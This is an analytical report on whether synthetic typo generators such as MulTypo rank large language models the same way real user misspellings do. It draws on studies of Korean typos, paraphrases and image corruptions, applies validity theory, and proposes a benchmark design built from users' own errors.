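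A fair standard for a synthetic test is therefore the agreement between two natural tests of the same task with similar questions, scoring and numbers of items. By that standard, the tau of 0.33 between synthetic and natural drops in *NoiseQA* is weak, because its natural sets agree better with each other. But a tau of 0.33 between two reading-comprehension benchmarks would be higher than that of any natural pair here. In search, the ten retrievers' drops on synthetic typos and on DL-Typo agreed much more closely, with a tau of 0.91, probably because the retrievers differed greatly in how well they handled typos.

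## Typo generators used to test large language models

Researchers have tested most large language models only on generated errors, so there are no results on real errors for comparison. This practice goes back at least to HELM, a broad evaluation of language models that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. They altered test items with typos and changes such as lower-case text, and based the robustness score on a model's worst result across the versions of each item. The score measures performance on altered text, not the drop from performance on the original, so an accurate model tends to score high even if errors reduce its accuracy more than they reduce that of other models.

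If two plausible typo generators rank the same models differently, at least one of those rankings must differ from the ranking on users' real errors. Researchers can compare generators this way without collecting any real errors.

### How MulTypo makes an error

MulTypo, which Zhao and colleagues published in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, models typing more closely than most other generators do. It multiplies the error rate by the number of words to get the number of typos, then adds them one at a time.

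For each typo, the program picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. It then halves that word's weight to spread the errors over the text. Within the word, it never picks the first letter, and the weight rises from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last, because people rarely mistype the beginning of a word. Finally, it replaces, deletes or transposes a letter (28.25% each) or inserts one (15.25%). Replacements come only from the keys directly to the left and right of the original letter.

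Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions at each size. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), multiple-choice questions about a passage (Belebele), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMMLU), school maths problems (MGSM) and translation (Flores200), in up to twelve languages. They added typos to the questions and passages, but not the instructions, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

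### Which models lose most

The published scores at the 10% rate cover the nine instruction-tuned models, averaged over tasks and languages:

| Model | Clean (computed here) | 10% typos | Drop in points (computed here) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
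| OLMo 2 13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |

The models rank in the same order with and without typos, so tau between the clean and noisy rankings is 1 (computed here). The drops in score differ by at most 2.3 points, while the clean scores span 43 points. Someone choosing among these models by average score would make the same choice either way.

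In relative terms, the smallest Gemma and OLMo models lost more than twice as much as the largest, but Qwen showed no such trend. Qwen3 4B lost the most points of all nine models, including some half its size. Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make models more robust to typos, and on some tasks the tuned models lost at least as much as their base versions.

Typos lowered maths scores the most. The Qwen models' average on MGSM fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest error rate, while their XNLI scores barely changed at a 10% error rate. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%, and a model that starts close to that score has little room to fall. On 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which need much longer reasoning, three Qwen models also did worse as typos increased.

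The effect of typos on each model varies widely by language, which the average doesn't show. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma loses 11.9% of its score in Russian and Qwen loses 4.7%, but in English Qwen loses 5.6% while Gemma's score rises by 2.0%. Gemma loses least in four of the eight languages for which Zhao and colleagues report results, and Qwen and OLMo in two each (computed here). Typos also change the order of the three families by score in two languages, with Gemma overtaking OLMo in English and Qwen overtaking Gemma in Russian.

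### Why human-looking errors may not act like human errors

In eleven of twelve languages, including English, people found MulTypo's errors significantly more natural than those of a simple generator that ignores the keyboard. Arabic was the exception. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, as the judge, MulTypo scored 13.5 for English and the simple generator scored 7.2. The paper describes this scale as out of 10, but 13.5 exceeds that, so the scores are presumably numbers of sentences out of 15, as in the test with people.

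The instructions probably helped MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard and gave errors influenced by "the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example, which is the property that distinguishes MulTypo from the program it was compared with. Gemini received the same instructions. Neither judge saw sentences that people had mistyped, so the test shows that MulTypo's typos look more natural than a cruder program's, but not how closely they resemble real ones.

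A closer check used human misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, which a program inserted into the test questions. Zhao and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B on these and on both generators, in four languages:

| Errors | Average of five tasks, 10% | Average, 40% | Average, 70% | MGSM, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generator | 49.8 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 12.0 |
| Inserted human misspellings | 51.4 | 42.4 | 32.2 | 16.4 |
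| MulTypo | 53.0 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 38.8 |

MulTypo is the mildest of the three on average (the averages were computed for this report). At 10%, the two generators differ from the result for human misspellings by the same amount, one too high and the other too low. At 70%, the simple generator is within a point of the human result, while MulTypo is almost nine points too high. MulTypo therefore predicts the damage from human misspellings less well than the simple generator, even though its errors look more human.

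This doesn't mean the simple generator models users better. The Wikipedia list also contains errors that replace one word with another of a different meaning, and users don't misspell 70% of their words. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two methods alter them, that would explain much of the gap in maths. But the result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models cope better with MulTypo's errors because they saw similar human typos in training. If familiarity were the main cause, the real misspellings should have been easy too.

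A realistic typo can still break a word into unfamiliar tokens, as happens in search. Hu and colleagues compared 18 ways of altering a question, including changes that imitate speech, and found that accuracy fell more when fewer of the original tokens survived (a correlation of 0.79). With 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while transposing or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Both kinds of change include realistic errors, such as hitting the next key or doubling a letter.

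The mix of errors therefore matters, even if each error is plausible. MulTypo replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 28% of its typos, but such errors were rare among the real ones from Yahoo! Answers. In tests by Hu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores about twice as much as swapped letters did (3.1 against 1.6 points; the second figure is computed here). People may often make these slips but correct them, so a generator that imitates typing accurately could still misrepresent the text that users send.

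MulTypo also spreads errors evenly across questions. At a rate of 10%, every 40-word question gets four typos, whereas about half of *NoiseQA*'s retyped questions had none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only physical keyboards, and that typing and autocorrect on phones produce different errors.

### Changing the kind of typo

A Korean study allows a comparison of several models under two generators, which no table in the MulTypo paper does. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so a slip can turn one valid syllable into another or break the block into loose letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, generated five kinds of typo in 35,030 Korean exam questions, at rates from 5% to 25%. They tested three models built for Korean (two sizes of EXAONE and one A.X model)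 and the multilingual Qwen3 4B.

Qwen scores highest with every kind of typo, followed by A.X, the larger EXAONE and the smaller one. That is also the order on clean questions. The drops, averaged over the five rates, are less consistent:

| Drop in points (computed here) | Neighbouring key | Missing final consonant | Repeated letter | Missing space | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
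| EXAONE 7.8B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| A.X Light | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Models can be ranked by how much each kind of typo lowers their scores. Tau between two such rankings ranges from −0.33 to 0.83 and averages 0.30 over the ten pairs of typo kinds. On a Korean maths benchmark with the same typos, tau averages 0.60, while the order of the models by score again never changes. All of these results were calculated for this report.

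Some of these reversals involve differences of a tenth of a point, but the effect of a typo type does depend on the model. With so many questions, the standard error of a drop in score is only about 0.2 points, even if typos change whether one answer in six is right. Swapped letters lower the larger EXAONE's score by 2.3 points more than neighbouring-key errors do, while the two types lower A.X's score by the same amount.

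Lee and Lee also checked their five kinds of typo against 729,755 errors that Korean users made while typing or dictating. They found that 96% fit at least one kind, but the kinds were not equally common. Among keyboard errors, 43.5% involved spaces, which hardly affect the models, and only 3.9% involved swapped letters, which hurt the larger EXAONE most. Weighting the drops by these frequencies shrinks the difference between the larger EXAONE and Qwen from 0.4 points to less than 0.1 (computed here). The weighting is rough because the generated rates count spaces and syllables separately, but it shows that a test that gives each kind of typo equal weight can create a difference in robustness that users would barely notice.

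Other scripts need different generators. Zhao and colleagues exclude Chinese because people usually type it by sound and then choose the characters, so errors can occur at either step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers similar input software for Japanese. It also describes READIN, a Chinese benchmark that covers mistakes in phonetic typing and speech recognition.

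### Changing the error rate or the seed

There is less evidence on error rates, since most studies plot scores by rate without tabulating them for each model. It is also unclear how accuracy changes as the rate rises. Low rates did no harm in Hu and colleagues' tests, but in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at a rate of 5%, then by another 6 points when the rate rose to 75%. If models differ this much in how they respond to rising error rates, their ranking by accuracy lost will depend on the rate tested.

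The difficulty of a typo test depends on the number of edits per word as well as the share of words mistyped. In Hu and colleagues' tests, three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, because a word with three wrong letters is often unrecoverable. Two toolkits that alter the same share of words can therefore produce tests of very different difficulty.

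The random seed matters little when the test is large. Lee and Lee generated their whole benchmark with three different seeds, and no model's average over all typos and rates changed by more than 0.07 points. The rankings by score and by drop were the same each time (tau 1, computed here). For one kind of typo at one rate, the largest difference between seeds was 0.57 points, about the same as the gap between Qwen's and A.X's averages.

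If that worst case is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, it would rise to about 3.4 points on a 1,000-question test (computed here). Most of Zhao and colleagues' test sets have at most 1,000 items per language, and MGSM has 250.

Even without typos, results vary between runs. Hu and colleagues gave their models the same clean questions twice, with settings meant to produce identical answers, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. With 200 questions, the size of most of their test sets, this variation alone gives a measured drop in accuracy a standard error of about 1.9 points (computed here). A doubled letter or missing space lowered accuracy by less than that on average, so ranking models by such small drops would take many repeated runs, and Hu and colleagues did five.

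### Stable rankings under paraphrase

The largest study of reworded questions found very stable rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by choosing a wording at random for every question, and tested 34 models.

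Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median score on the reworded versions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Most models still scored lower on the reworded versions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, and only one did worse. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording for 15–30% of the questions.

The high tau is largely due to the choice of models, whose average accuracy ranged from 24%, no better than guessing, to 87%. Among the 561 pairs that 34 models form, a tau of 0.9 corresponds to about 28 reversals (computed here), most likely between models with similar accuracy. The random versions also include some original questions, which favours agreement. Lunardi and colleagues did not compare how the models rank by accuracy lost.

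This is only indirect evidence about typos. Paraphrases are spelled correctly, so they don't break familiar tokens into fragments. But they can stop a model from recognising a question it has memorised, which Lunardi and colleagues suspect happened on older benchmarks. A language model's paraphrase may even make a question easier by using more standard language. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the paraphrases, was also one of the models tested.

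One study suggests that word-level edits, such as typos, and paraphrases differ in which models they affect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered eight benchmarks with typos and other word-level edits, paraphrases, added context, and stray characters around the prompt. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level edit lowered each model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points on average. The worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points but no other model's by more than 1.2.

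Across the eight models, the drops from word-level edits have a tau of 0.36 with the drops from paraphrases, 0.21 with those from stray characters and 0.07 with those from added context (computed here). With so few models, all three values could be due to chance. The word-level edits also include merged words and deleted function words, so these figures don't isolate the effect of typos.

The rankings by score were also less stable than in the paraphrase study. A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even one swap between neighbours counted as a change, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. Formatting disturbed the order more than some edits that resemble typing errors. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 when they added quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 when they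 split words or added spaces around punctuation.

### Commercial models and real users

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have been superseded by newer models, and their results depend on how much reasoning they were allowed. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and lost 9.3 points under the most damaging word-level edit, almost as much as the smallest Llama model. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos, extra spaces and deleted words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

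Hu and colleagues found that reasoning helped Qwen3 8B much more. On 164 maths problems, neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 6.8 points with reasoning switched off and 1.8 with it on. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o fell from 90% to 70% on 100 maths problems when they contained swapped letters, even though it reasoned step by step. If reasoning protects some models and not others, switching it on or off could change how models rank by the size of their drop.

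Tests in health care also use generated errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026), Joshi, Mehta and colleagues altered inputs for three tasks by adding typos, replacing words with others that sound alike, and leaving words out. They compared a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a version of BERT for medical text. In 56% of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. These comparisons overlap heavily because each condition is counted three or four times, under different measures.

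The model that looked more fragile changed with the task. In sentiment classification of short texts, performance fell by at least 5% in 28 of 36 comparisons for GPT and 17 for Llama. In classification of medical abstracts, it fell that much in 8 comparisons for GPT and 21 for Llama (sums computed here). Errors occasionally helped. For example, the model correctly classified one abstract about gallbladder cancer under digestive diseases only after an error altered "carcinoma" or "cancer".

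Joshi and colleagues write that the errors they used don't capture the full variety of patients' writing, and they plan to add data from real users. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) already cites drops of 20% to 33% from generated typos and similar changes as evidence for its prediction that legal AI will do much worse for people without a lawyer than its benchmark scores suggest.

No study from 2026 appears to have tested the same large language models on both generated typos and misspelled prompts from real users. The closest is Zhao and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia misspellings. However, a program inserted those misspellings, and the comparison covers only one model, so it cannot show whether a ranking would change.

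## What disagreement means for the validity of a benchmark

A synthetic typo benchmark may still be valid for some conclusions even if it ranks models differently from a benchmark built from real errors, because validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring how well models solve such problems. They want a clearer justification when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

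Many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Convergent, predictive and content validity

Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) add in *Measurement and Fairness* that those other tests must already have been validated, because otherwise agreement gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that makes the same substitution, which would hide their shared flaw.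 Similarly, two benchmarks whose typo generators never remove a space can rank models identically without measuring how the models handle missing spaces.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret when neither test has been validated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that either benchmark may be wrong, or both may be sound measures of different things. A natural test isn't automatically better. *NoiseQA*'s retyped questions contain real slips but few misspellings by people who don't know the correct spelling, and natural tests can also disagree with one another. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for auditing benchmarks, retrieves individual test items so people can see which ones reverse a ranking.

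A typo test should also rank models more like other typo tests do than like tests of something else, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ, a test of social bias, lacks this property when scored by accuracy, because it ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

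A typo test may mostly measure general ability. *Benchmark^2* (2026) rates a benchmark's consistency as high if its model rankings have an average Kendall's tau above 0.7 with those of other benchmarks in its field. A typo test could exceed that threshold without measuring robustness, since the same test without typos often exceeds it too.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, such as how models perform for users. It has content validity if it covers the errors that occur, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Researchers can check content validity without running a model, by counting errors in a log as Lee and Lee did for Korean.

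Realistic typos do not guarantee that a benchmark will predict the effects of real errors well. MulTypo's errors look more human than a simple generator's, but at high error rates they were worse predictors of the damage from human misspellings. In search, crude random edits produced almost the same ranking of retrievers as real misspellings.

### Four conclusions from one typo test

Suppose models A and B have clean scores $c_A$ and $c_B$, and lose $n_A$ and $n_B$ points on users' real errors. A synthetic test measures the drops $s_A$ and $s_B$ instead. People use such results to support four different conclusions:

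| Conclusion | In symbols | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will score higher than B on user text | $c_A - n_A > c_B - n_B$ | Score rankings agree among models as close as A and B, and the clean ranking does not predict as well | B scores clearly higher on real errors |
| A loses less than B | $n_A < n_B$ | Drop rankings agree, on tests large enough to measure drops | A clearly loses more on real errors |
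| A will lose a given number of points | $n_A \approx s_A$ | Drops of similar size on user text | A different loss, even if all rankings agree |
| A repair that helps here will help users | $c_{A'} - n_{A'} > c_A - n_A$, where A′ is the repaired model | Both versions of the model tested on user text | The gain vanishes or turns into a loss |

A benchmark can rank models consistently even when changes in wording affect some models more than others. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), rewording that kept the meaning barely altered the order of models on MMLU (tau 0.98), but larger models tended to lose more points (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss).

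Conclusions about accuracy losses also require much larger tests. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what users want from short requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but with random typos its accuracy fell by nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The test used 500 requests and one random seed. If typos changed whether one answer in twenty was right, each drop would have a standard error of about 1 point (computed here). When the smaller of two drops is only about a point, a ratio of nine could become three or thirty with another seed.

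Predicting how much real typos will lower a model's score is the most demanding use of a synthetic benchmark. In *NoiseQA*, synthetic typos lowered scores far more than real ones did, even though both ranked the models by score in the same order.

A synthetic benchmark can correctly show that a fix helps even when it greatly underestimates accuracy on real errors. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested a language model called LLaDA on 400 school maths problems, once with swapped letters and once with human misspellings inserted. Accuracy was 37% with the swaps and 76.5% with the misspellings, partly because the misspellings left all numbers intact. The study also tested a new way of estimating how confident the model should be in each answer. It measured the quality of the estimates by the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The new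 method raised that probability from 0.575 to 0.665 with swaps and from 0.633 to 0.781 with misspellings.

For a repair, the share of messages that contain errors matters as well. Say it gains $g$ points on messages with errors but costs $h$ points on clean ones. If a share $p$ of all messages contains errors, the repair helps users on average only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

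A repair that gains 5 points on mistyped messages and loses 1 point on clean ones improves the overall score only if more than one message in six contains an error. Between 10% and 20% of search queries contain errors, so the repair could raise or lower the overall score on them. It would improve the score on a synthetic test in which every message is misspelled, whatever the error rate in real use.

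### Stress tests and forecasts

Some researchers use synthetic typos for reasons unrelated to how people type. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) studies how models respond when the same text is split into different tokens. It uses typos as a comparison because they change the visible text as well as the split. In programming tasks, it adds typos only to the plain-language description, so that any change in the results comes from the altered instructions and not from broken code. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares several kinds of error to see whether they disturb the same parts of a model, since two errors can have similar effects on the output but different effects inside the model.

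For this purpose, control matters more than realism. A researcher can change one letter, hold everything else fixed, and then increase the number of typos. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos to prompts for two large open models, performance fell fairly steadily, whereas extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks had irregular effects. These findings are not about users, so a different ranking on users' errors would not undermine them.

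Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, similarly defend synthetic image tests, although they found that such tests predict results on natural images poorly. They worry that people will cite their study to argue for stopping research on artificial corruptions. Images altered to fool a classifier, for example, are a security problem whether or not they resemble ordinary photographs.

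The objection is that people read benchmark scores as forecasts of performance in real use. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) note that averaging over test prompts makes sense if the prompts are a random sample of real use, which they generally are not. Developers of typo tests often encourage people to read the scores as forecasts. The study of 41 models describes its random edits as realistic noise of the kind found in production, and Zhao and colleagues present MulTypo as a closer match to real users' patterns.

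Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. On that view, calling a test a stress test does not answer the objection if the test's main effect is to steer buyers. The label is an adequate defence for conclusions about what a model can withstand or how it fails. But once a typo score appears on a leaderboard of competing products, readers will draw at least the first conclusion in the table, and the developer must give them evidence for it.

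### What image recognition found with more models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers, far more systems than any study of typos has compared on both synthetic and real errors. The classifiers name the object in a photograph and were trained mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, such as blur, noise and artificial fog. The natural tests used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers gathered by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set.

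Taori and colleagues argue that neither scores nor drops measure robustness properly. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the new images but loses much more. To judge whether that loss is unusual, one has to know what a model with 90% on the original images normally scores on the new ones. They therefore fit a curve, β, through models trained in the ordinary way, which predicts new accuracy from original accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its actual result and the prediction:

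$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

If the curve predicted 72% for the first model and 84% for the second (invented values), their effective robustness would be +3 and −8 points.

Clean accuracy explains nearly all the differences between ordinary models on ImageNetV2. After adjusting for clean accuracy, robustness to the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. The highest correlations, 0.61 and 0.52, were for two sets of video frames.

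Typo scores closely follow clean scores. For the nine instruction-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues tested at a 10% typo rate, a linear fit to the clean scores explains 99.8% of the variation in typo scores (computed here). Effective robustness, the difference between a model's typo score and the score the fit predicts, ranges from −1.3 points for Qwen3 4B to +0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The smallest OLMo model looked fragile because it lost 9.5% of its score, but its typo score is slightly higher than the fit predicts.

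In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest that researchers may not need to measure robustness so much. They gave nine language models 24 versions of each question, with changes such as paraphrases and added random strings, and counted how often a model's answer stayed the same across all 24. Across six datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency.

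Much of that figure reflects differences between easy and hard datasets, which don't help anyone choose between models on one task. On BoolQ, two versions of the open model gpt-oss were one point apart in performance, but the larger answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller 56%, a gap that clean performance would not have revealed.

Two later studies of images reached more favourable conclusions about synthetic tests. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) studied which corruptions a synthetic test should include. They trained models on one corruption at a time and checked which others each model learned to handle. They used the results to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs and colour distortions. They then correlated the performance drops of 21 models on various synthetic tests with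 their drops on five natural ones.

Tests built from six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six groups. Using three corruptions from every group gave 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C, the standard synthetic test. Tests that drew too heavily on one group did worse. The gains are modest, but covering every group evenly would suit typo benchmarks, because many typo generators make only letter errors and don't produce missing spaces, phonetic spellings or confused words.

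In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with scores on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.76, and they concluded that researchers don't need to collect such photographs.

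| Study | Natural images | What the study correlates | Correlation with synthetic corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Robustness, adjusted for clean accuracy on the natural test | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Drops | 0.86 (ImageNet-C) |
| Laugros and colleagues | Average of five sets | Drops | 0.70 (ImageNet-C) |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Bad weather and night | Scores | 0.76 |

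The most striking contrast is on ImageNetV2, where similar corruptions gave correlations of 0.24 and 0.86. The most likely reason is the adjustment for clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues state that their models have comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from a small 18-layer network to a much larger one trained on extra data. If the more accurate models lose fewer points on both tests, the drops on the two tests will correlate even if no model is unusually robust. Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores of models published between 2015 and 2023, and the newer models can be expected to score higher in all weather conditions.

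The content of the tests differs too. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that aren't blurred or noisy, so there is little reason to expect resistance to blur to help. Real bad weather is more like a set of corruptions that includes artificial snow and fog.

A synthetic corruption that resembles a real one does not reliably predict results on it. Synthetic snow predicted results in real snow well (0.87), but synthetic fog predicted results in real fog poorly (0.35), and less well than synthetic frost did (0.68).

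The image studies also show that a corruption can predict real results without being useful for training. Taori and colleagues found that blur and changes in brightness predicted results on new photographs better than other corruptions did, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to those photographs. Training can even raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on real data. Models trained on images designed to fool them were on average 6.7 points above the curve on one set of video frames. Among models of one common design, however, such training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 points, because it reduced accuracy in general. Similarly, the BERT version trained on all three kinds of error in *NoiseQA* loses about 0.7 points less on real typos than plain BERT does (computed here) but still scores lower on them.

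### A decisive test for typos

A test that could settle the question for language models would start from messages that users typed into a working product. The messages would have to be unpublished, so that no model could have trained on them. Two people would independently correct each message, and the researchers would discard any that the two interpreted differently. Experts would then supply reference answers for the rest.

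Each message would appear in five versions:

| Version | Errors | What the step from the previous version isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | – |
| Toolkit default | Random edits at the usual rate | – |
| Matched rate | Random edits in random words, as many per message as the user made | Number and spread of errors |
| Matched placement | Random edits in the words the user mistyped | Which words contain errors |
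| Natural | The user's own errors | Form of the errors |

These versions would separate the effect of the number of typos from the effect of their kind, which *NoiseQA* could not do. All versions need to be scored the same way, because Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was a stronger predictor of similarity between two benchmarks than a shared subject.

The number of misspelled messages a test needs depends on how precisely it must measure drops. Under the assumptions of the example in the first section, drops measured with 1,000 misspelled messages have a reliability of 0.56, and drops measured with 10,000 have a reliability of 0.93 (computed here). If one message in five contains an error, a log must hold 50,000 messages to supply 10,000 misspelled ones.

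The models should include many with similar clean scores, whose drops need little adjustment. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement both for the whole range of models and for groups of neighbours in the ranking. Some of the models should have trained on synthetic typos, and some should have a spelling corrector in front, since these are the systems that synthetic tests have misjudged in search. If two unrelated tests rank $n$ models, tau has a standard deviation of

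$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

around zero. That is 0.49 for four models, as in *NoiseQA*, and 0.11 for forty.

Each synthetic version needs about ten random seeds, and each model several runs on the same text.

The analysis has to avoid mistaking chance for agreement, which can happen when synthetic and natural drops are compared in the usual way. Both drops are measured from the same clean score, so a model that scored high on the clean test by luck appears to lose more on both. If the models did not really differ and the three scores had independent chance errors of equal size, the two drops would still correlate at 0.5, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.33 (computed here).

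Splitting the messages into two random halves, as in the earlier reliability check, also solves this problem. The researchers would rank the models by their natural drops on one half, then try to predict that ranking from three rankings on the other half, based on natural drops, synthetic drops and clean scores. The prediction from natural drops shows how much agreement is possible with that many messages. It also replaces fixed thresholds such as 0.7, which Perlitz and colleagues advise against. The researchers would repeat the split many times and do the same for rankings by score.

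Desai and colleagues' method for calculating intervals on tau is to resample the messages and whole families of models, then recalculate everything. They resample families because versions from the same developer tend to behave alike, so forty models from five families contain much less information than forty unrelated ones.

The synthetic test supports conclusions about which models lose the least performance when the input contains typos if synthetic drops predict the drops on one half of the natural errors about as well as drops on the other half do, and clearly better than clean scores do. It doesn't support those conclusions if synthetic drops predict no better than clean scores while natural drops predict better. If the drops on the two natural halves don't predict each other, either the models hardly differ in robustness or the test is too small, and no typo generator could have ranked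 them correctly.
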